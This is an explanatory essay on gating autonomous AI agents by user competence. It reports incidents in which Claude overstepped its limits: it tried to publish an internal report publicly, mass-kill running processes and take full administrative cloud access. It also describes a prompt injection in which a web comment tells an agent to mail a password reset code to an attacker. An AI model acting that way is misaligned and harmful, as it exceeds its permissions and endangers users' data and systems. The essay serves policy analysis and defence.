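# Should Access to Autonomous AI Be Gated by User Competence?

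## What it means to gate an AI agent by user competence

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent may work toward a goal for hours, editing files or sending messages without anyone checking each step. A competence gate restricts a feature to people who have shown they can use it safely, as a driving test does for cars. AI companies currently offer agents, paid or free, to almost anyone with an account. The question is whether the more autonomous features should have such a gate.

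*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper treats this as a choice separate from capability, although people often use "more autonomous" to mean "more capable". A very able agent that has to consult its user before every action, for example, has low autonomy. If the paper is right, a gate need not shut anyone out of the product, because a company could sell the same model to everybody and vary only how much it does alone.

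### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues follow one request through five levels, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a desktop it shares with the user.

1. User as operator. The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code once the user starts on a dataset. It acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion.
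2. User as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, handing over the reading and keeping the hypotheses and the data analysis. They work in parallel and share a document. If the agent starts looping, or cites papers that don't exist, the user can take over that part of the work.
3. User as consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and stops to ask which topics deserve deeper reading and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but can't take the controls.
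4. User as approver. The user says beforehand which actions need permission, for example anything behind a login screen. The agent then picks its own sources and datasets. It comes back when it needs a password or a sign-off, such as on a report format that it has already chosen.
5. User as observer. The agent returns a finished report, with code and figures. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

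The skills a user needs change from level to level. At level 1 the user mostly needs to know economics. At level 2 Feng and colleagues warn that the learning curve may be steep, because the user has to find out what the agent does well before dividing the work sensibly. At level 4 the user needs the narrower skill of paying attention to a stream of requests, most of which are fine. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at this level. At level 5 any remaining skills would seem to be writing a request that the agent can interpret correctly for hours without supervision and seeing from a log that something has gone wrong. A gate would therefore have to specify which competence it requires, since a good economist might be a poor approver.

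The levels also blur in use. An approver who says yes to everything is in practice an observer. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money by itself is not much more dangerous than one that can earn it after a single click of approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts (requests an agent makes before it acts). The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. The 97% does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern routine commands, as Anthropic concedes. But it does mean that a product can be designed for level 4 while many of its users treat it as level 5.

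### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose a gate called the autonomy certificate, a digital document that would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. It would run private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Adding a tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to reapply, perhaps through a quicker procedure if the change was small.

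They suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". Testers first set a success threshold and run the agent alone. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user joins but only approves or rejects, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user starts giving advice, as at level 3, and so on down. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needs to succeed.

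The standby user can be a person or another AI, and the procedure doesn't vary that user's skill, which looks like a real gap. A coding agent might pass the threshold with an experienced programmer's yes or no but not with a beginner's, so the same agent would be rated level 4 with the first and level 3 with the second. A certificate based on the first test would be of little use to the beginner. Autonomy certificates rate agents assuming some unspecified user, whereas a competence gate takes the agent as given and rates the user.

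Companies that deploy agents have begun to consider the setting in which an agent will be used. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil in which reviewers first assess what an agent can do and then separately decide how much of it to allow. The second decision depends on risk, the organisation's readiness and whether people can undo the agent's actions. People can undo a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled repository by restoring the earlier version, but they can't undo the control commands an agent sends to a chemical process. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three of their five permission levels, where people either do the work themselves or supervise an agent whose actions they can approve, reverse or mitigate. The permission applies to an application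 in its setting, and the organisation is responsible for it.

### Accidents and misuse

A gate on users can aim at two different harms. One is the accident, where the user means well and the agent does damage anyway. Anthropic gives three examples from its own offices, all of which an automatic check stopped:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead.
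- In a long session, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude reached for a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Nobody in these stories wanted harm. The users worked at an AI company and presumably knew more about agents than most people do, but their knowledge did not stop the agent from trying. At best, a competent user makes it more likely that someone notices in time, or words the task so that the problem never comes up.

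Less experienced users may not know that they are responsible for noticing problems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over. Others hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. A competence gate would aim to catch misunderstandings like these.

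The other harm is deliberate misuse. A test of whether people can operate an agent would stop only the clumsy attackers among those who want to use one to break into a hospital's network. Companies usually address misuse through vetted access, which they grant based on a person's identity, profession or purpose. But a passport check doesn't show whether someone will notice that an agent is about to delete the wrong database.

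One common kind of attack falls between the two. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read. The help page for OpenAI's now-retired *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent comes across a malicious comment on a website, with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's inbox and send it to the attacker. The attacker acts on purpose but is not the user, so vetting users does nothing to stop the attack. User competence might help a little. OpenAI advised people to connect only the apps a task needs and to avoid open-ended requests, such as asking the agent to handle all their email. A competence test could cover those precautions, but the agent's maker has to provide the rest of the defence.

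### What opens agent features in late 2026

Most people need only an account to use an AI agent. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that acts across a person's apps and files and can stay with a project for hours. It is available in the desktop app on every plan, including the free one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Using it on the web or on phones requires an eligible paid plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, and users of the Free and Go plans can't create tasks that start automatically when, for example, an email arrives.

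The older ChatGPT agent had been stricter. OpenAI restricted it to paying customers, capped Plus subscribers at 40 requests a month and left it off in corporate (Enterprise) workspaces until the owner switched it on. It also told users that the agent required no technical skills. With ChatGPT Work, OpenAI has reversed the corporate default and gives ordinary members of eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces access unless an administrator removes it. Administrators must still turn on some features, including tasks triggered by outside events in those workspaces and the shared agents that teams build for repeated work. The shared agents were off at launch for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

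Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan for people who work interactively in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, and any administrator can switch auto mode off. Individual users get a one-time notice, and the documentation includes a warning that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

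Anthropic made the change because, in its own tests, the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. If software reviews an agent's actions better than a typical user does, the user's skill at reviewing them may matter less, which would weaken the case for a competence gate. Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves when the changes affect important production systems, and there the user's skill matters as much as before.

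Anthropic and OpenAI both make users take an extra step to reach the settings with the fewest checks. Claude Code users who want to skip nearly all permission prompts have to choose a separate mode, for instance by typing a startup option with the word "dangerously" in its name. OpenAI tells developers that Codex, its programming agent, sends approval requests to the user by default, and that "full access" removes both those requests and the limits on what the agent can reach. In the desktop app, OpenAI says, users must enable full access in the settings before it appears in the menu. Taking these steps shows that a user found the setting and wanted it. The steps don't deter many people, as Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions.

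Access can also depend on age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of ChatGPT, with extra protections, for people who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18. Adults placed there by mistake can leave by proving their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Of the ordinary conditions on access, age is perhaps the closest to a judgement about the user's maturity, but it is still far from a judgement about whether the user can supervise an agent.

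### Vetted access for cyber work

The strictest conditions apply to computer security, where the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the leading labs were converging on selective access for their most cyber-capable models. The public got Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some high-risk security and biology questions to a different model.

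Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. They need a government photo ID, a description of their security work, and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and writing attack tools, and only organisations qualify. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

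Red Team Access contains the nearest thing to a skill test. An in-house team of authorised attackers can support its application with published research, a redacted test report, or members' certifications in offensive security, which people earn by examination. Small testing firms that lack other credentials must employ at least two certified testers. But the tier allows up to 75 approved users per organisation, and most of them need not hold a certificate. The certificates also test whether someone can break into a computer system. Supervising an agent while it does so is a different skill, and Anthropic does not list a test of it among the requirements.

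OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals of security requests on certain models, and its Red tier, for approved organisations, allows more advanced work and gives access to specialised models. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI says individuals must be 18 or over and have a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key, a small device that makes the account harder to hijack. A paid plan doesn't guarantee approval, and even after approval, someone has to turn on the reduced refusals. Reviewers may ask an organisation about its "cybersecurity capabilities", which is a competence question of a kind, though it relies on the applicant's own description.

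Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires users to pass a skill test before they turn on a general-purpose agent. Their cyber programmes accept proof of skill, but only as one kind of evidence that an applicant is a genuine professional. Approval changes which requests the model will help with. It doesn't change how long the agent may run unattended, which is a separate setting that unvetted users can already increase.

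### What the law asks of users

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer than the companies do to requiring competence, but it places the requirement on organisations. Article 4 obliges providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures, as best they can, to give their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf a sufficient level of AI literacy. It doesn't require an exam, and it doesn't cover customers. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as giving an agent control of a household's bank account.

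Two further articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, in this example the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is a legal competence gate, but a limited one, because the deployer decides who is competent and a general-purpose agent does not become high-risk merely by being autonomous.

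Under the Act's original timetable, Article 4 applied from February 2025 and most of the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. It also proposed replacing the obligation in Article 4 with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect a company's current obligations, and the dates are best checked against the current consolidated version.

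American proposals would instead gate the models themselves. In early December 2026 Congress had three major bills or drafts on frontier AI before it, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Companies would still decide who may run a permitted model as an agent, and at what level.

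### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators have long had to decide what people can safely do without an expert. Prescription drugs require a professional intermediary, a licensed person who decides whether and how someone may use a product. The doctor rules out patients whose other illnesses make the drug dangerous, chooses the dose, explains which symptoms matter and can end the treatment. In a nonprescription switch, the regulator allows sale without a prescription, and the patient takes over those jobs with only a label for help. Before agreeing to a switch, regulators apply a legal test of whether the drug still needs professional supervision, and companies support their case with studies of how ordinary consumers read the label and use the product. The US Food and Drug Administration made such a switch in 2023 for Opill, a daily contraceptive pill.

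Before a prescription drug can be sold over the counter, the company studies whether a sample of likely buyers, including people who should not take it, can decide correctly whether to use it. If enough of them can, anyone can buy the drug without being tested individually. If too many get it wrong, the company can rewrite the label and try again, or the drug stays prescription-only. For AI agents, this approach would be an alternative to licensing each user, and it would put the burden of proof on the maker rather than on the person who wants to use the agent.

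The comparison with drugs is loose because a drug that moves from prescription to over-the-counter sale has usually been used under doctors' supervision for years, whereas most agents went on sale without an intermediary. The closest equivalent is the workplace administrator, who can open a feature to one group of colleagues and close it to another. But administrators need no licence to do this, and nothing obliges them to check whether a given colleague can handle the agent. People who use agents on a personal plan have no administrator.

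## Arguments for and against, and when a gate pays off

The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* requires a prescription to dispense any drug that is "not safe for use except under the supervision of" a licensed practitioner. A drug may need this supervision because of its toxicity or other potential for harm, the method of its use, or the "collateral measures" its use requires. Companies may market other drugs without a prescription, according to a rule on nonprescription drugs from the US drug regulator, the FDA (2024). No comparable law covers AI agents, but each of these three reasons has a rough equivalent for them.

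An agent's potential for harm depends heavily on what the user connects to it, whereas a drug's depends mainly on the substance and the dose. An agent that sorts copies of holiday photos can do little damage, while the same agent with access to a company's payroll could pay the wrong people. A regulator would therefore have to rate an agent together with its permissions.

The method of use matters because some products are harder to handle, as an injection is harder than a tablet. Using an agent involves wording the request, choosing which apps to connect and sometimes answering permission prompts. A company can make all this easier without changing the model. The programmer Simon Willison tried Claude Cowork when Anthropic launched it in January 2026 and concluded, in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), that it was essentially Claude Code with a less intimidating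 interface. He explained that it also came with a ready-made sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits which files the agent can reach, so users didn't need to know what a sandbox was.

Collateral measures for a drug might include regular blood tests. For coding agents, *Twelve quick tips for AI-assisted coding in science* recommends comparable measures, such as saving a working version before the agent changes anything, granting only the permissions the task needs and keeping the agent away from production systems. Many programmers do these things out of habit, but someone who wants help with household accounts may never have made a backup. Software could make one automatically.

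The statute's phrase about supervision is the hardest part to apply to AI agents. To be prescription-only, a drug must be dangerous without a practitioner's supervision but safe enough to use with it. The equivalent for an agent would be a task it does well with a skilled user and badly with an unskilled one. Anthropic's accounts of near-accidents among its own staff suggest that skill often won't make that difference.

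### The case for a gate

People who can't tell a safe task from a dangerous one can't protect themselves by being careful. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists three skills people need to hand work to agents: communicating with them reliably, judging what they can do and recognising how they fail. It warns that, given the history of technology, nobody should take these skills for granted. It recommends training, better interfaces, and rules that limit delegation according to how sensitive the task is.

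Misjudgement may be worst among people who know a little about a subject. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) divides a user's knowledge into strong, mixed and weak domains, and treats the mixed ones as the main danger. An accountant probably knows she can't check an agent's medical advice, but she might wrongly believe she can check its reading of a foreign tax rule. A single exam in using agents would miss this problem, because she could pass it and still misjudge the tax rule.

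A stronger reason for a gate is that an agent may harm people other than its user. Someone who takes the wrong pill mostly harms themselves, but an agent with an email account can send a client's medical file to the wrong address. The client didn't choose the agent and had no chance to read the warnings. The argument for driving tests is much the same, since a bad driver endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

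Another argument for gating is that some mistakes can't be undone. People learn most software by getting things wrong, which works as long as they can recover. But a payment or a published document may be impossible to take back, and an agent can repeat an error many times before its user looks. This supports restricting particular actions, but not long unattended runs in general, since a beginner could safely leave an agent working all night on copies of files in a sandbox.

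### Tiers and licences

Several authors have proposed gates, but few of these gates would test whether a person can handle an agent. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would sort AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and contains deliberately limited models that anyone can use, even anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development and requires registration and identity checks, which become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems, which vetted organisations could use for approved purposes, with logging. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers.

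These bodies would rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier. A mid-range model that can act for long periods with authority over outside actions would move toward Tier 3 on autonomy alone, and any system offered "for autonomous operation" would start in Tier 3. Read literally, the scheme would take ChatGPT Work away from most individuals. It would also give access to a careless company with a respectable purpose, because it does not test skill.

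*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for cybersecurity, gives some weight to competence. Its top tier is for "keystone defenders", such as the makers of major operating systems, partly because their maturity lets them use new technology effectively. Their good security also makes it harder for attackers to steal their access. This competence is the organisation's, and the sample tiers don't require any employee to demonstrate it.

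*Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) proposes a competence gate for agents that carry out scientific research. Users would have to train and pass a test on responsible use to get a licence. Each session would be recorded under the licence number, auditors would review the logs, and irresponsible users could lose their licence. Researchers might also have to submit each project to a committee first, as they do for clinical studies.

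*The AI Driver's Licence*, a broader proposal on the forum LessWrong, would require one licence for all advanced AI. Getting it would take an estimated five to twelve hours, including an online course and an exam, but the proposal leaves the syllabus open. It suggests covering the systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, so an agent's autonomy alone wouldn't require a licence. Independent organisations could issue the licences, and the cheapest and most convenient ones would probably do best, as the proposal predicts. That would give every issuer a reason to make the exam easy.

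Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, took the US military as their model in *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military* (2023), a TIME article. The military entrusts powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30. It requires them to complete courses, apprenticeships or oral exams for particular tasks. It also gives them checklists, because qualified people get tired and bored, and it tests whole units together. Even an officer with authority to release weapons must ask the ship's captain before launching certain types. The example therefore supports exams as one part of a larger system, and someone using an agent at home lacks most of that system.

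### Paternalism

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan rejects prescription requirements altogether. In *Three arguments against prescription requirements* (2012), she argues that patients have a right to medicate themselves for the same reasons that they have a right to refuse treatment. *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate* (Roberts, 2020) retells an example from Flanigan's later book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*. Frida's doctor recommends insulin for her diabetes, but she prefers diet and exercise, and nobody may force her to take the drug. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but he wants insulin, and no pharmacist will sell it to him. Both go against medical advice about their own health, but only Frida is allowed to follow her preference.

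The argument extends easily to agents. People are allowed to delete their own photos by hand, so it seems odd to require a licence before they give an agent access to them. Flanigan's argument is weaker here in one respect, because she gives special weight to decisions about a person's own body. Her other main point, that people know their own priorities better than experts do, applies fully. A freelancer, for example, may know that her old invoices are worthless and that saving an afternoon matters a lot to her.

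A reply in the same journal, *Reconciling informed consent with prescription drug requirements* (2012), points out that people who defend informed consent usually support seat-belt laws too, so respect for consent evidently allows some coercion. Flanigan herself accepts a check on competence. According to Roberts, Flanigan would put dangerous drugs behind the pharmacy counter, where a pharmacist could refuse buyers who seem unable to make the decision until they show that they can.

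Roberts explains how the pharmacist would do this. The buyer has to show that they can take in information, choose suitable means to an end, and form and revise a plan for their life. The riskier the decision is by the buyer's own values, the higher the standard. If the standard is too high, many people lose the freedom to medicate themselves, and if it is too low, people who need protection don't get it. In one example, Frank wants Valium for headaches that he blames on grinding his teeth. The pharmacist doubts the diagnosis, warns him about drowsiness and alcohol, and asks him to explain his reasons. Frank has to understand the risk he is taking, but he doesn't have to be right about what causes his headaches.

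A check on understanding would let through someone who knows that an agent may wreck his files and accepts the risk, whereas a competence gate would require him to show that he can use the agent without wrecking them. When only the user could be harmed, the argument from paternalism seems to permit a check on understanding and not much more. The argument has much less force when others could be hurt, and Flanigan accepts that the right to self-medicate is limited in such cases.

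Flanigan also doubts that prescription laws protect people. *Three arguments against prescription requirements* cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found more fatal poisonings in countries that enforced such laws than in countries that didn't. Peltzman suggested that a doctor's approval makes strong drugs seem safe. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the laws, but certification could plausibly have a similar effect with AI agents. Certified users may stop watching an agent that they would otherwise have monitored.

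### Access, competition and privacy

A test takes time and money, which some people can spare more easily than others. *The AI Driver's Licence* estimates that a British driving licence costs about $2,000 and takes three to six months, and says the AI version should be cheap or sponsored. Subsidies and free retakes would help, but an exam could still shut out people with little schooling or poor eyesight. An agent that fills in forms might help some of them more than it would help a programmer. Probasco and Murdick likewise concede that barriers to access and a less diverse field of users are possible drawbacks.

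Licensing can also protect established businesses. The LessWrong proposal itself mentions licences for florists, which restrict entry and raise prices but have little to do with safety. A commenter on the proposal predicts that AI licences would do more to block competition than to make AI safer. Licensing users is an awkward way to block competition, since the leading companies would lose customers too. But it could still favour those companies if small rivals struggled to afford the fixed expense of checking licences, or if each company issued its own certificate and users stayed with the company that had certified them. Toh and Jain accept that restricting access to frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands.

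Many of these schemes would also record who uses AI and how. *Risks of AI Scientists* calls for logging every session, and Probasco and Murdick suggest a personal identifier, like a driver's licence number, for certain dangerous uses. According to CyberScoop, a draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would make providers link each agent to its operator's identity. If an agent reads someone's email and calendar, its session logs could reveal much of that person's life.

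A competence test doesn't require users to identify themselves. A company could put a short exercise in its app and unlock a feature for whoever completes it, without learning their name. People could cheat, but those who cheat on a test meant to protect their own files mainly put themselves at risk. Identity matters more when the aim is to keep out attackers or hold someone responsible for harm to others.

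People can also avoid a gate by using software that has none. OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger built as a weekend project and released in November 2025, is an agent that people install on their own computers. It can manage files, check email and shop online, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S. *Agents Unleashed* explains that the program is free and works with models from many developers, including ones that run locally. If everything runs on the user's own machine, no company can make the user pass an exam first. Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish powerful models regardless of the rules. They claim only that their tiers would make uncontrolled frontier systems rarer and more expensive.

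This objection is more serious for gates meant to prevent misuse than for those meant to prevent accidents. An attacker has a reason to spend an evening installing OpenClaw, while a careless beginner may give up. But a tedious gate might lead some beginners to install it too, and they would lose whatever protection the commercial product offered.

### Making agents safe for the least skilled user

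A company could design an agent that its least skilled users can use safely, instead of choosing who may use it. When Anthropic launched Cowork, it advised people to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company PromptArmor made the same objection, because Anthropic had designed the product for non-technical users.

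Willison's habits support the case for safer design. He is an experienced programmer who would presumably pass any reasonable exam on agents, yet he admits to running Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. He says Cowork's default sandbox at least gives a protection that this habit lacks, so a beginner using Cowork may have been better protected than he was. A competence test measures what people know, and experts may be more inclined to turn safeguards off because they know how.

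Besides a sandbox, an agent could come with automatic backups, a delay before emails are sent and a block on large payments. It could also adjust to its user. Under the scheme in *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration*, it would interrupt a lawyer less often on legal questions and more often on engineering ones. This avoids a single pass-or-fail test, but it relies on users to declare their own expertise, and those who overrate themselves in a neighbouring field may declare it wrongly.

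Lawmakers could place requirements on the companies that provide agents rather than on users, as Warner's draft would. The Federal Trade Commission would certify independent bodies to vet these companies. The companies would also have to build in controls that let users clearly grant and withdraw permission.

Safer design has limits, though. A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from leaking the files inside it, and the vulnerability in the Security Boulevard report had carried over to Cowork from Claude Code. Willison notes that Anthropic can't guarantee that nobody will find a new attack. Some protections also make the product useless for certain jobs. A database administrator, for example, can't do much with an agent that isn't allowed to access the database. It may therefore be best to put the competence gate on the setting that removes the protections and leave the protected version open to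 everybody.

### A decision rule

A gate does some good and some harm, and a little algebra is enough to compare them. Suppose people apply to use an autonomous feature, and each is either suitable or unsuitable.

- q is the share of applicants who are unsuitable.
- B is the benefit to each suitable user.
- H is the net harm from each unsuitable user.
- s is the share of suitable applicants the gate admits.
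- t is the share of unsuitable applicants it stops.
- c is the cost of the gate per applicant.

Open access is worth (1 − q)B − qH per applicant. With a gate, the value is s(1 − q)B − (1 − t)qH − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that the gate is better when

tqH > (1 − s)(1 − q)B + c

The left side is the harm the gate prevents. The right side is the benefit that suitable people lose by failing the test, plus the cost of running the test.

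Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are unsuitable. Suppose also that B is 1 and that the gate admits 90% of suitable people and stops 60% of unsuitable ones, at no cost. It then turns away 90 suitable people and 60 unsuitable ones.

| Harm per unsuitable user (H) | Open access | Gate | No feature at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 770 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 750 | 750 | 0 |
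| 5 | 400 | 610 | 0 |
| 10 | −100 | 410 | 0 |
| 25 | −1,600 | −190 | 0 |

The gate breaks even at H = 1.5, when the 60 accidents it prevents are worth as much as the 90 users it loses. When H is between 9 and 20.25, open access does more harm than good but gated access is still worthwhile, so the gate makes it possible to offer a feature that would otherwise be better withdrawn. For a similar reason, the FDA allows extra conditions of sale for drugs that a label alone can't make safe enough.

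The break-even point depends heavily on how common unsuitable users are. If they made up 1% of applicants instead of 10%, H would have to exceed 16.5. It also depends on which suitable people the gate turns away. If the 90 turned away in the original example would have gained twice as much as the other suitable applicants, the break-even point would double to 3.

Even a modest cost can outweigh a gate's other effects, because every applicant bears it. The FDA estimates that consumers would save $33.62 per purchase (range $0 to $67.23) in access costs such as travel, waiting and out-of-pocket payments if a drug moved from prescription to conditional nonprescription sale. If a gate for agents cost that much per applicant and the feature was worth $100 to a suitable user, stopping an unsuitable user would have to prevent about $710 of harm for the gate to break even, compared with $150 if the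 gate were free. A short exercise in an app would probably take less than $33.62 worth of a person's time, while a twelve-hour course would take much more.

The calculation so far assumes that people who fail go without an agent. Suppose instead that half of them, suitable and unsuitable alike, install an ungated one. If the ungated agent is just as useful and no more dangerous, the gate's advantage at H = 5 shrinks from 210 to 105. If it is twice as dangerous when unsuitable people use it, the total falls to 355, below the 400 from open access.

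Applicants may also disagree with everyone else about the gate. Suppose 1 unit of the harm falls on the unsuitable user and 4 on other people. Applicants together gain 800 under open access and 770 with the gate, so they have reason to oppose it. Other people lose 400 under open access and only 160 with the gate. The total for everyone is 610 with the gate and 400 without it. Someone who shares Flanigan's views might leave out harm that informed users accept for themselves, but the 4 units that fall on others would still count.

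A gate does much worse if accidents depend on the agent's reliability and have little to do with the user's skill. The 100 accidents then happen to skilled and unskilled users alike, so the test can't identify who will have them. Turning away 10% of all users prevents 10 accidents and loses 90 satisfactory users. At H = 5 the total is 360, again worse than open access. Such a gate beats open access only when H exceeds 9, and at that level it would be better to withdraw the feature.

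In that case it makes more sense to test the agent. Speaking to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman describes such a proposal for medical AI. An AI system would first have to match the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases. Its licence would expire after a year or two. The licence might let it take patients' histories but not prescribe without a clinician.

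Even when skill does matter, making the product safer can be better than adding a gate. In the original example with H = 5, the gate is worth 610. A redesign that cuts H to 2 is worth 700 with nobody turned away, and any redesign that brings H below 2.9 would beat the gate. If the new protections also reduced the benefit to suitable users by a tenth, H would have to fall below 2. A company could also gate the redesigned product. With H at 2 and the benefit unchanged, that would raise the total from 700 to 730 before the gate's own cost. A cost of 0.03 per applicant, or 3% of what the feature is worth to a suitable user, would cancel the gain.

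## Comprehension and self-selection studies

Applying the decision rule to a real gate requires measuring how many suitable people it turns away and how many unsuitable people it stops. Drug companies already measure this for labels before a drug switches from prescription to nonprescription sale. The FDA (2023) described their studies in a briefing document on Opill, a daily contraceptive pill. The agency wrote it for outside advisers before deciding on the switch, and its reviewers reported many of the company's results.

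### Testing whether people understand a label

A label comprehension study starts from a list of the most important messages on the label. The company sets a target comprehension rate for each message in advance, based on what could happen to someone who misunderstands it. For serious warnings, such as the one telling people who have had breast cancer not to take Opill, the target is usually 90%.

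The company then recruits people, usually 300 to 600, including many who don't need the drug, because anyone might pick up the box in a shop. They read the label at their own pace and answer an interviewer's questions. They can look back at the label as often as they like, so the study doesn't test their memory. Many of the questions describe an imaginary person. One question in the Opill study described a woman who had had breast cancer, then asked whether she could use the pill and what the label said about it.

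The FDA asks companies to recruit about a third of participants from people with limited literacy, meaning those who read at or below an American eighth-grade level (age 13 or 14). These people make up roughly the same share of the population. A study that left them out would make a difficult label look clearer than it is.

More than 90% of participants must answer correctly to meet a 90% target, because the FDA applies the target to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. In the Opill study, 91.6% of participants knew that they should start a new pack the day after finishing the old one, but the lower end of the interval was 88.8%, so the label missed the target. With 477 participants, about 93% had to answer correctly to meet it, and a smaller study would have needed a higher percentage.

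A drug that misses a target can still be approved for sale without a prescription, because the FDA weighs the harm the misunderstanding could do against the drug's benefits. Health Canada's *Guidance on switching from prescription to non-prescription status* generally expects a target of 80% or more, depending on the risk. It also rejects online questionnaires as evidence of comprehension because of their greater risk of bias. An AI company would probably want to test its users with such a questionnaire inside its own app.

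### What people understood about Opill

The company marked 14 messages as most important, and its protocol defined success as reaching the target on all of them. The label reached the target on seven. The table shows the share of participants who, by the FDA's scoring, answered correctly on four of the 14 messages and on the warning about emergency contraception, which the company had classed as less important.

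| Message | Everyone (477) | Normal literacy (351) | Limited literacy (126) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet every day | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Do not use if you have or have had breast cancer | 83.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| Ask a doctor first about bleeding between periods | 86.0% | 87.2% | 82.5% |
| Use a condom for two days after a late or missed tablet | 83.2% | 87.7% | 70.6% |
| Do not use as an emergency contraceptive | 75.5% | 82.1% | 57.1% |

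Nearly everyone understood the daily routine, but they had more trouble with its exceptions. Three of the seven misses concerned when to use a condom as a backup. Users of an AI agent might likewise learn the routine and still not know what to do when a long task fails halfway through.

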